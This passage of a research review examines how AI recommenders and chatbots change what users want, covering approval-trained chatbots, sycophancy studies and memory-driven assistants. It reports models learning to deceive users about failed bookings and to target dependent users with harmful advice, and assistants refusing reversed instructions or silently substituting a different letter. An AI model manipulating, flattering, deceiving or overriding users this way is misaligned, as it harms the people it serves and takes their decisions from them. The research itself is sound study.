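They also judged the optimal policy under each objective in five examples. Only the constrained objective and ParetoUD never led to a policy they considered clearly undesirable, and the policies from both nearly always did nothing. Real-time reward clearly failed only in Bob's case.

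All eight objectives are flawed, but another might not be, and designers can also combine the eight. For example, the penalty in the 2022 feed simulation amounted to adding real-time, initial and natural-shift reward. Over H steps, that sum is −100H − 200 for pushing Bob and 30H for leaving him alone. A system using it would therefore never push Bob, but it would never nudge Diana either.

### Giving no credit for changing people

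A system can raise someone's scores by giving them what they already like, or by changing them so that they like what they get. Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objectives, proposed in 2022, give the system no credit for effects it produces by changing the person. In training, the system scores its actions as if the person had changed only as much as they would have without the system. Carroll and colleagues group these objectives with natural-shift reward. They protect natural Bob, because each push scores −100 no matter how many there are.

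The method removes the system's incentive to change people, but the system can still change them by accident. Training treats the clickbait reader as still trusting, so a system that misleads the reader is neither rewarded nor penalized for the loss of trust. The method is safe only if such side effects are mild, a property Farquhar and colleagues call stability. Carroll and colleagues say the simulated recommender in Farquhar and colleagues' paper shows that many real settings probably lack stability.

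This is why the 2024 paper's definition of an influence incentive includes side effects. Some earlier definitions counted only influence that benefits the system. Those are better for testing whether a system has a motive to manipulate, but the broader definition is more useful for predicting whether people will change.

### Is there such a thing as doing nothing?

Natural-shift reward, constrained reward, ParetoUD and the definition of an influence incentive all compare the system with doing nothing. In Bob's case the comparison is simple, because the service can choose not to show the videos. But a feed has to show something. Researchers have compared feeds with chronological order, random recommendations, other recommenders or no platform at all.

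In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat honest news as the "do nothing" option, a choice they admit is somewhat arbitrary. A different choice can make two objectives designed to prevent harmful influence preserve it instead. Suppose a site already runs on clickbait and its designers treat that as doing nothing. The constrained objective would then require readers to lose their trust, because that would have happened anyway. ParetoUD would not allow a switch to honest news, because the trusting reader scores clickbait at 8 every time and news at only 5.

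Chronological order isn't neutral either. In the experiment on X, people who had used the algorithmic feed were still following accounts it had introduced them to, so it could influence what they saw even in a chronological feed. A chatbot that stops replying to someone in distress is technically doing nothing, but its silence can affect that person too.

The comparison makes most sense before a launch, when not building the system is still an option. A company can then withhold the system from a random group of people to estimate what would happen without it. After years of use, there may be no unaffected people left to compare with. The researchers advise designers to be more cautious about influence when the baseline is hard to define, which is sensible but doesn't tell them which baseline to use.

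### Teaching and therapy under ParetoUD

Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to permit helpful influence, since tutors and therapy chatbots are meant to change people. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which means that every version of the person scores the policy at least as high as doing nothing. The rule works in Taylor's case because the cook, the teacher and the undecided Taylor would all rather have either career than stay stuck. ParetoUD therefore has the AI talk Taylor into one of the two careers, but doesn't specify which.

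It can allow unpleasant treatment too, because each version scores the whole policy instead of each step. Suppose a man who is afraid of flying scores each of five therapy sessions at −2 and each of the next 12 months without the fear at +3. The total is 26, so he approves, and his recovered self presumably would too. Neither a heavy drinker who doesn't want to stop nor a pupil who would rather never learn algebra would approve. This is close to ordinary consent for adults, but it is a poor rule for schools, which teach many things that children would refuse if they could.

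The rule also gives a veto to every version of the person that any policy could produce. If the therapy chatbot could convince the man that all therapists are frauds, the version of him who believed this could block the treatment, even though the chatbot's policy doesn't involve convincing him. A more persuasive system may therefore face more vetoes. Designers could leave such versions out, but they would then have to decide which versions count, which ParetoUD was supposed to make unnecessary.

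In the paper's fifth example, ParetoUD seems too permissive. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than his target. The AI can raise his target to three by making him anxious about dehydration. He then drinks two units, which every version of Charlie considers better than one, so ParetoUD permits the AI's influence. But the score he gives his own situation falls from −1 to −5, mostly because of the anxiety. The rule compares how each version would score the amount he drinks, without accounting for whether Charlie would mind becoming the anxious version.

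The researchers mark this result as hard to assess. They also acknowledge that people in their model cannot directly score a change from one version of themselves to another. That limitation matters more than they suggest, because it weakens their claim that ParetoUD is guaranteed not to harm any version of the person.

### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who include Carroll, question whether a system should aim to satisfy preferences at all. They think this aim is reasonable for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip. For a system that helps someone with many parts of life over a long period, they propose norms that suit its role and that the people affected would negotiate and agree on. A general assistant would follow a shared ideal of what a good assistant does.

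Zhi-Xuan and colleagues first consider a smaller change, serving the preferences a person would have if better informed. This would probably protect Bob, since much of the videos' appeal depends on his believing them. It would not help with Derek, who already knows that poetry won't make him happy. His values change when he becomes a poet, and the new ones are no better or worse informed than the old. They also doubt that a system should resolve such cases by weighting a person's past, present and future selves, partly because this treats one person as a collection of separate moments.

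Bob and Diana have identical scores, so a rule based only on those scores cannot distinguish them. Norms could still lead the two systems to act differently. A video service could have a norm against promoting material that someone has asked not to see, while a personal trainer's job includes encouragement, within limits the client sets.

Derek's case is harder, because people disagree about whether a good friend would encourage him or warn him. The proposal also leaves part of the problem to whoever negotiates the norms, and influence can change norms just as it can change preferences. Carroll and colleagues note that their model could describe a whole society whose shared preferences change. A widely used system could then make people across a society more comfortable with whatever the system already does, as the video service does with Bob.

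### Limits on how a system may change someone

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) respond to the eight objectives. They accept that systems will inevitably influence what people want, but object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. Their claim that doing nothing always satisfies ParetoUD is too strong, because every version of Taylor prefers either career to doing nothing.

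They propose instead that a system should increase the person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, within limits on how it may change them. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity, and values. One limit, called inner coherence, adds up how strongly the layers conflict at each step and rules out any policy whose total is too high. Bob's and Diana's scores don't include this information. Diana may value her health even when she is too tired to want a nudge, so exercise could reduce the conflict between her layers. Natural Bob may have no layer that wants conspiracy videos.

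Another limit, reflective endorsement, rejects a policy if the person would be too dissatisfied with it afterwards. Kanwal and Tran measure this from the person's final state, so the limit has the same weakness as final reward. Influenced Bob is delighted with what the service did to him. Inner coherence might not protect him either, since a complete convert may have less inner conflict than someone with doubts. Kanwal and Tran also want limits that protect people from manipulation and false beliefs, and Bob's protection would depend mainly on those. They present the mathematics as a starting point, and it does not settle how much conflict or regret is too much.

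Philosophers have similarly debated nudges, such as a canteen putting fruit where people will see it first. In Carroll and colleagues' account, Paul and Sunstein consider a nudge legitimate if people judge themselves better off afterwards. Pettigrew objects that the nudge may have manipulated that judgement, and suggests requiring people's approval both before and after. Adding his condition to reflective endorsement would protect natural Bob, but also stop the trainer from nudging Diana off the sofa.

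## Chatbots trained on their users' approval

Bob approves of the service that showed him conspiracy videos once the videos have converted him. Chatbot users also rate a reply after reading it, by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This is partly why the researchers who devised the Bob example compared training on ratings to final reward, in which the person scores the system after it has influenced them.

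This training makes well-rated replies more likely, so nobody has to program the chatbot to estimate what each user will like. The chatbot bases each reply on the whole conversation, including any stored notes about the user, so training can make it favor a type of reply when it sees clues that tend to go with approval of that type.

Suppose people who are tempted to start smoking again ask a chatbot for advice. Most are independent, and 80% of them approve of honest advice while 10% approve of encouragement to smoke. But 2% of users depend heavily on the chatbot, and 30% of them approve of honest advice while 90% approve of encouragement to smoke.

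| Policy | Approval from all users | Approval from dependent users |
|---|---|---|
| Honest advice for everyone | 79.0% | 30% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 11.6% | 90% |
| Encouragement for dependent users only | 80.2% | 90% |

The last policy earns the most approval, but only 1.2 percentage points more than honesty. A company could easily mistake that difference for a modest improvement in quality.

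### Picking out the users who can be swayed

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training would produce such a policy. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations.

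| Setting | The simulated user | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to give in to a harmful urge, such as drinking or theft | Support for the urge | To encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | Wants a flight, room, table or ticket, and can't see that the booking tool has failed | Not hearing about the failure | To claim success, or to cast doubt on the trip |
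| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Trying it, which the simulation made a good experience | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | Reveals an opinion while asking a question | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, and also in other models with up to 27 billion parameters.

At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. The researchers considered this unrealistic for therapy, so they added users who rated harmful replies poorly. The chatbot received notes on each user's history and character, which described exploitable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It still did so when the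 notes did not describe anyone as gullible.

The researchers designed the exploitable users to reward harmful replies, so the experiment shows that training can find a weakness. It doesn't show that 2% of real users have one, though the researchers argue that a small minority plausibly do. Training on paid raters' judgments makes such targeting harder, because a chatbot usually has no information about the person who will rate it and can only learn what pleases raters on average. But companies have a reason to train on users' ratings, which are free and plentiful.

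The chatbot learned harmful behaviour even though its training horizon was only one or two replies per conversation. In the simulated news feed, polarising a user increased the reward only after more than eight posts, because the user's tastes had to change first. The chatbot's users were ready to reward the harmful reply immediately. The researchers also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and did not produce much more harm.

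### Remedies that made the harm harder to see

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to stop the harmful therapy advice, even when they made up 75% of the data. But it improved the chatbot's scores on public tests, which made the problem harder to spot.

Those tests were already poor at detecting the behaviour, since general tests seldom include the clues that trigger it. Training on exploitable users often left scores for sycophancy and toxic language unchanged, and when only 2% of the therapy users were exploitable, the trained model scored the same as the original.

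The other remedy used a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out conversations it judged harmful before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions of the filter was clearly best. In the booking setting, the chatbot no longer learned to lie about failed bookings, but it learned to talk people out of booking instead. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the chatbot still learned to be harmful from the borderline conversations that remained.

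When the researchers let a therapy model write out its reasoning before it replied, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Quite often it expressed a willingness to deceive people for their own good. This is weak evidence of what produced the replies, because models' written reasoning doesn't always match how they reach an answer.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

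A few months later, on 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT too agreeable. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, covering matters such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In a shorter account published a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term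 feedback. Neither account gives figures for the separate changes, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. A small trial suggested that users liked the model, and OpenAI decided to release it. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so a model that had learned to win approval would tend to do well regardless of how its advice affected people.

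By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even if user trials looked good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some releases.

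Two of OpenAI's other plans could create new problems. OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but this can also reward a model for changing what satisfies them, which is what the simulated feeds did. It also promised more ways to personalise ChatGPT, which could give the model more clues about what each user wants to hear.

The April update affected enough users that OpenAI noticed within days. A model that flattered only the most dependent 2% of users would probably draw far fewer complaints, and expert testers might never see the behaviour.

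### Whether a profile makes a chatbot more agreeable

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Agreeing with someone who is right doesn't count, so a fair test has to establish whether the model should agree with each claim. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) did this for 3,298 messages written for invented users and measured how often 14 models failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting.

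When the models had no information about the user, their rates ranged from 0.2% to 48%. The researchers then put other text before the message.

| What the model read first | Average change in wrongful agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A one-paragraph profile of the user | +7.0 |
| The profile, then a long conversation with that user | +3.5 |
| The profile, then long technical questions and answers | +2.4 |
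| A long conversation with that user or another, but no profile | +1.7 to +2.6 |
| Somebody else's profile | Little change |
| Long technical questions and answers only | −1.5 |

The user's own profile raised the rate in all 14 models, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The newest models in the test, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, already have successors.

Conversations with real people gave similar results. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, then tested whether models given this history were too agreeable when advising on personal conflicts. Short memory profiles based on the students' chats increased this excessive agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. The profiles made no significant difference for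 GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. OpenAI had written in 2025 that memory sometimes worsened sycophancy but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. These later studies suggest the effect is common but not universal.

A model can become more agreeable without tailoring its replies to the user. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), only 5.5% of sycophantic cases were specific to a few profiles, while most questions that drew sycophancy did so with most profiles. Having a profile may therefore make a model more agreeable in general. This seems to conflict with Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test, in which somebody else's profile had a small effect. But they had written each message for a particular user, so a stranger's profile may have seemed irrelevant.

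Jain and colleagues found clearer evidence of tailoring when they asked two models to explain political topics. The explanations reflected a student's views more closely only when the model had inferred those views accurately. The students rated GPT-4.1 Mini's understanding of their politics as at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45%.

### Whether people reward agreement

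Training on approval should increase sycophancy only if people approve of sycophantic replies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked three large collections of human ratings and found that people preferred the more agreeable reply slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Much of this gap came from cases where agreement was appropriate.

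When someone made an invalid moral claim, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies. It was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, where recruited raters from five countries compare replies in a study of diverse values. Training chatbots on public votes may therefore reward agreement most strongly in some of the cases where people need an objection. But the two collections also contain different conversations and models, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of who did the rating.

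*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes experiments in which sycophantic advice made people less willing to repair a personal conflict. The sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Yet participants trusted it more, rated its replies more highly and were more inclined to use it again. A company that trained on either ratings or return visits would therefore have rewarded the sycophantic model.

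Sycophancy can also develop without human ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI grader that rewarded qualities such as supportiveness and empathy. The model wrongly agreed about 3 percentage points more often than models trained to show the opposite qualities. The researchers deliberately chose qualities likely to cause sycophancy, so the figure does not measure how common the problem is.

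### How far a chatbot can move people

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary decisions about purchases or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

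One version of GPT-4o tried to help. A second had the hidden aim of steering the person to a particular harmful option, and its instructions promised 100 points for doing so. A third had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics.

| Result | Helpful version | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: shifted to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: shifted to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
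| Emotional problems: shifted to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: shifted to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

Most participants still called the manipulative versions helpful. In the purchase scenarios, 13% of those who faced only the hidden aim mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, as did 29% of those who also faced the tactics. The researchers hadn't asked about motives, so others may have been suspicious without saying so.

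Participants weren't spending their own money or dealing with their own friends, so they may have given in more easily than they would in real life. All three versions were also given the participant's personality scores, so the experiment shows that the hidden aim mattered, but not whether tailoring the conversation to personality made it more effective.

A much longer experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), found far less influence. The researchers built a chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they set one group's chatbot to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

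The covert arguments shifted support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero. They shifted a broader three-question measure by a small but statistically significant 0.034 standard deviations. The single open conversation shifted support by 21 percentage points and the broader measure by 0.36 standard deviations.

The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade its users. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added an economics story and conversation starters to create openings. When the subject came up, a typical conversation included 54 words on it, compared with 212 with the open chatbot. This limited exposure explains only part of the difference in effect, however. After adjusting for exposure, the researchers estimated an effect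 of 0.068 standard deviations. People whose earlier chats offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

The 21-point figure may overstate the lasting effect, because the researchers measured it immediately after the conversation. In an earlier test with the same participants, a chatbot's positive account of social media shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations at first, but the shift had shrunk to 0.10 three weeks later.

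These results are good evidence that slipping occasional arguments into ordinary chats does little to change the average person's politics, but weaker evidence about chatbots trained on approval. The researchers gave the chatbot a fixed message, so it could not learn what worked on each user. The average effect could also be small even if a vulnerable minority were strongly affected. If 2% of users had shifted by 0.36 standard deviations and nobody else had, the average shift would have been only 0.007 standard deviations, well below what the study could reliably detect.

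Sabour and colleagues' participants discussed the decision itself at length, which probably explains much of the difference. People who ask a chatbot whether to leave a job or resume drinking do the same. They bring up the subject themselves and want a full answer. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than a year earlier.

### Which of these cases count as manipulation

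Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe four criteria that definitions of manipulation draw on:

- **Incentive:** influencing the person increases the system's reward in training.
- **Intent:** the behaviour looks like the result of planning how to achieve an objective. This does not require consciousness.
- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
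- **Harm:** on one definition, the person would have been better off overall if the system had not acted.

They don't insist on all four, but they consider covertness a likely requirement. Influence that people know about is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. Harm is harder to settle because it depends on values. A change of opinion about basic income, for example, is not clearly good or bad for the person.

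| Case | Incentive | Intent | Covertness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot | Yes | Disputed | Yes, in the simulation | Yes, to simulated users |
| GPT-4o update | Probably | No evidence | Partial, since many users noticed the flattery | Possible, but OpenAI did not measure it |
| Sycophancy with a user profile | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Likely if users act on the false claims |
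| Sabour and colleagues' hidden aim | In the instructions, not in training | Yes, as instructed | Mostly | Only in imaginary decisions |
| Velez and colleagues' covert arguments | None from training | Yes, as instructed | Mostly, though users found the chatbot slightly more biased | Not shown |
| Velez and colleagues' open conversation | None from training | Yes, as instructed | Little, since people recognised the persuasion | Not shown |

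Carroll and colleagues focus mainly on manipulation that designers did not intend. The experiments with real people are less relevant here, because researchers told the chatbots whom to influence and in which direction. The therapy chatbot is the most relevant example, but its users were simulated.

Whether the therapy chatbot meets the intent criterion depends on what counts as planning. It reliably gave harmful advice to the users who would reward it, and its written reasoning sometimes described deceiving them. But it could also have learned a simple link between certain clues and certain replies. One test Carroll and colleagues discuss is whether a system would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. The booking results don't show this, because the chatbot that lied about bookings was trained without the filter, and the one that discouraged them was trained separately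 with it.

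## Assistants whose memory overrules a new instruction

An assistant that remembers earlier conversations can hold people to what they used to want. Sycophantic chatbots make the opposite mistake and give too much weight to what a user says now. Lumière's prototype kept a profile of each user's skills between sessions, but a current assistant may keep years of conversation and, with permission, a record of what appears on the screen.

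### What assistants remember

OpenAI's *Dreaming*, published in June 2026, describes how ChatGPT's memory has grown. In 2024, the chatbot saved facts only on a strong cue, such as a user telling it to remember a trip. A year later, OpenAI added a background process that also drew on past chats. The 2026 version relies on that process and revises memories as time passes, so "going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore in July 2026". Users can read and correct a summary. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that ChatGPT also shows some, but not all, of the remembered context behind a personalised reply.

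OpenAI tests whether the memory carries useful facts forward, follows preferences and stays current. For example, a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas should get vegetarian ones. The case is harder if she asks for a beef stew recipe. She may be cooking for her father, or she may have started eating meat. A test that rewarded consistency with the stored preference would penalize the assistant for correctly giving her the beef recipe.

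### From screenshots to motives

Some researchers want assistants to infer why people do things as well as what they like. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts with screenshots taken as a person types and clicks. One language model describes what the person is doing. Another groups descriptions from the same day that conflict or form a pattern, and writes an explanation for each group. It then repeats the process on the explanations from several days.

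One observation can support several explanations. If someone juggles administrative tasks and also volunteers for extra duties, the system may conclude that she takes on too much. If she has left important work unfinished, the same juggling may look like procrastination.

Nine people let the software record their screens for at least four days, then rated statements about themselves from −3 to 3. The inferred motives scored 1.17 for revealing something important about the person, while statements from an older method, which mostly reports facts and habits, scored −0.37. For accuracy, the motives scored 1.30 and the older method's statements scored 1.72, but this difference was not statistically significant.

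These ratings are weak evidence that the motives were real. People readily accept descriptions that would fit almost anyone, such as being overcommitted, and the study did not compare the statements with ones written about somebody else. Some participants especially valued insights they had never put into words, but those were the hardest for them to check.

Zhao and colleagues' system also made errors. One student thought that several of its statements about her were skewed because it had observed her only during spring break. Another participant was shown a statement that cooking with friends conflicted with his research. He agreed that it did, but not that this was a problem. The system had found a real pattern but added a judgement about how he should live, and Zhao and colleagues see a risk of paternalism in this.

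They also built an agent that uses these inferences to suggest help. For a student who was writing a report and tended to switch to social media when unsure, it proposed small tasks with planned breaks, while a standard agent proposed an outline. Twelve other people rated both kinds of suggestion from 1 to 7. They rated the motive-based suggestions higher for addressing underlying needs (4.60 against 3.84) and the two kinds equally useful for the immediate task (4.87 each). The researchers also had agents attempt a sample of both kinds. The agents completed 72% of them, and participants rated the quality of the work slightly below neutral on average.

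### Learning when to step in

A proactive agent offers help before anyone asks, as Clippy did. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Coco, which monitors the desktop through screenshots and logs of mouse and keyboard actions. At each step it writes down what the user is doing, what she probably wants, and whether to offer help. It stores these notes, infers her habits from them, and uses both the notes and the inferred habits in later decisions.

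Coco counts an accepted suggestion as a success and a rejected one as a mistake. If it learned only from those reactions, it could learn to stay silent, because silence is never rejected and produces no new evidence. So it also checks for past moments when the user got stuck, repeated an operation or asked an AI for help, and counts its earlier silence as a mistake. People learning a skill also get stuck and repeat things, so this rule could misread practice as a need for help. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the rule finds possible opportunities, not confirmed wishes.

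Ten people used Coco for a week. The researchers scored it by F1, which combines how many of its offers people wanted with how many wanted offers it made:

F1 = 2 × helpful offers ÷ (2 × helpful offers + unwanted offers + missed opportunities)

The average rose from 0.199 to 0.515. For a single user, that would be a drop from about eight errors per helpful offer to about two. But the study counted a missed opportunity only when someone asked Coco for help, and everyone used the adaptive version, so some of the improvement may have come from people learning how to use it.

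In a separate test with four simulated types of user, adaptation helped some much more than others. With one small model, the best score rose from 0.14 to 0.84 for an eager, hands-on user, but only from 0.39 to 0.43 for a learner who wanted help only when stuck. The researchers also warn that such an agent may overfit to short-lived behaviour, and recommend letting users inspect, correct and reset what it has learned.

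### When the user changes her mind

*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) studies what happens when a new instruction conflicts with the assistant's picture of the user. Yang calls it "relational schema lock-in" when the assistant lets this picture override the instruction without the user's permission. Initial reward, an objective that judges everything by a person's starting preferences, has a similar fault.

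Yang first collected 118 public reports related to the problem, covering assistants and companion chatbots. In one, a user asked for one more image prompt, calling it a final attempt. The assistant listed the day's earlier "final" attempts, accused the user of procrastinating and refused. Another assistant cited a remark about poor sleep when it declined an unrelated technical request. People choose which experiences to post, so the reports show what the problem looks like but not how common it is.

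The next study tested six models. A simulated executive spent ten rounds discussing her decision, four months earlier, to remove a senior employee named Alex. In some runs she was sure she had been right, in others she wavered but kept returning to that view, and in the rest she came to regret removing him. She then reversed her position without giving a reason. If she had come to regret the removal, she asked for an announcement ruling out Alex's return. Otherwise, she asked for an email offering him full reinstatement.

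In another scenario, a founder discussed taking a company public, decided during the conversation to keep it private, and asked for an email telling the board. Yang separated emails that carried out the decision from ones that replaced it with a pause or delay.

| Model | Alex letters delivered, out of 45 | Delivered letters with unrequested changes | Board emails that followed the decision, out of 15 | Board emails that replaced it | Board emails withheld |
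|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 14 |
| GLM-5 | 34 | 13 | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 | 29 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44 | 8 | 1 | 11 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 (GPT-5.4 for the board email) | 45 | 9 | 0 | 13 | 2 |

Five of the models wrote all 130 letters when they received the Alex requests with no earlier conversation, so the history caused the resistance. Yang could no longer get access to Gemini for this test. The direction of the reversal also mattered. Kimi and GLM mostly resisted bringing Alex back and rarely resisted shutting him out, while Claude resisted both. Kimi also delivered fewer letters after the executive had admitted doubts (4 of 15) than after she had been sure (8 of 15).

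Checking only whether the assistant wrote what the user asked for misses some interference. DeepSeek nearly always wrote the letter, but it often added apologies or self-blame that the executive hadn't requested. In the board scenario, 9 of 90 responses carried out the founder's decision, 36 replaced it and 45 withheld the email.

A good colleague might also ask why someone had suddenly reversed a major decision. In 38 of the 41 cases where Claude didn't write the Alex letter, it asked the executive to explain or reconsider. It refused outright in the other three. Yang scored the first response, so 4 in 45 measures how often Claude wrote the letter immediately, not how often the executive would eventually have received it. The comparison without history also removed everything the model had learned about the case, so it can't show whether the model resisted because of its picture of the executive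 or because of facts about Alex.

When the executive later invited the models' opinions, 268 of 270 responses took a position based on the earlier conversation. GPT-5.5 did so every time, although it had delivered every letter. A model can therefore remember the history and disagree with a request while still carrying it out, so lock-in depends on how an assistant uses its memory, not just on whether it has one.

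### People who sent the wrong letter

Yang's third study tested how 360 American adults responded to each kind of interference. Participants managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a start-up, chose their reasons for supporting it, and worked with an assistant on a letter recommending it to others. Sixteen days later in the story, the main investor withdrew $6,000. Every participant chose to withdraw completely, signed a statement saying so, and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter.

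The assistant was a script that responded in one of six ways. It wrote the letter, questioned the decision using the participant's own main reason, questioned it without mentioning the past, offered its opinion but let the participant decline, openly objected, or presented a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the change.

| Assistant's response | Sent a cancellation | Sent a suspension | Sent nothing | Said afterwards that they wanted suspension |
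|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the requested letter | 88% | n/a | 12% | 43% |
| Questioned it, citing their main reason | 47% | n/a | 53% | 65% |
| Questioned it without citing the past | 55% | n/a | 45% | 57% |
| Offered an opinion | 61% | n/a | 39% | 57% |
| Openly objected | 60% | n/a | 40% | 60% |
| Substituted a suspension letter | 12% | 75% | 13% | 70% |

Three-quarters of the people who received the substituted letter sent it. They rated the assistant as no more inclined to question their decision than did people who got the letter they had requested. Open objections from the assistant stopped many people from sending anything, but everyone who did send a letter sent the one they had requested. Hidden substitution is more dangerous than open objection because the user has no obvious reason to challenge it.

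Of the 45 people who sent the letter, 34 said afterwards that they wanted to suspend the investment and 11 still wanted to cancel, so the 75% is not the share of people whom the letter misled against their wishes. Many participants seem not to have been firmly committed to their decision. Even among the 60 who got the letter they had asked for, 26 preferred suspension in the end.

Yang asked people whether they wanted what they had sent only after they had read and sent a letter, which may have changed their minds. Of those who sent the suspension, 76% said they did, compared with at most 64% of those who sent the requested cancellation. A company that took these answers as evidence that the substitution was good service would be making the same mistake as a video service that let Bob judge his own conversion after the fact.

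Participants could request changes but could not edit the letter themselves, and no real money was at stake. The experiment covered one scenario and one kind of document. The assistant followed a script, so the 75% measures how people reacted to a substitution, not how often real assistants make one. Yang excluded 125 people who took part during a period of suspiciously fast responses, though including them hardly changed the main result. None of the three studies ran a controlled test of memory that lasts between sessions. The model tests used one long conversation, and Yang considers it plausible but unproven that stored memories have the same effect.

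### Too much past or too much present

Yang calls lock-in a "temporal counterpoint to sycophancy". Bayes' rule shows how an assistant can trust the past too much. Suppose an assistant is 95% sure, after months of conversation, that a founder wants to take her company public. She then asks it to write an email saying the company will stay private. A founder who wants to stay private would make this request 90% of the time, and one who still wants to go public would make it 1% of the time, perhaps in a moment of panic. The probability that she wants to go public therefore falls from 95% to about 17%. If the assistant overestimates that 1% as 20%, it gives her clear instruction too little weight and remains 81% sure that she wants to go public.

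Better estimates would solve only part of the problem. Even if the assistant were right that the founder would regret her decision, it is her company, and the assistant could tell her its doubts and then write what she asked for. Sycophancy is mainly a failure to tell the truth, whereas lock-in takes decisions away from the user, so an assistant can have both faults. It might praise a weak business plan and then refuse to help the founder abandon it. Designers who reward objections to correct sycophancy should also check that the assistant still follows the user's decision after objecting.

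### When the past should win

In one of Yang's public reports, a programmer who wanted to learn software design told the assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. The programmer later asked for a complete class, a self-contained block of code, and was delighted when the assistant refused because of the earlier rule.

Yang sees permission as the difference between the two cases. The programmer had set a lasting rule, whereas the user who wanted another image prompt had never asked the assistant to police procrastination. The programmer also set the rule expecting this kind of request, much as someone sets a screen-time limit on her phone expecting that she will later want to ignore it. If an assistant had instead withheld the code because it inferred from screenshots that the programmer wanted to learn, the result would have been the same, but the programmer would not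 have given permission.

The programmer was delighted afterwards, but that alone doesn't justify the refusal. Someone with a deadline in an hour might have been furious. As a reasonable compromise, the assistant could mention the rule, ask whether it still applies, and write the code if the programmer says it doesn't. A rule meant to survive temptation could require more, such as a day's delay, if the person chose that in advance.

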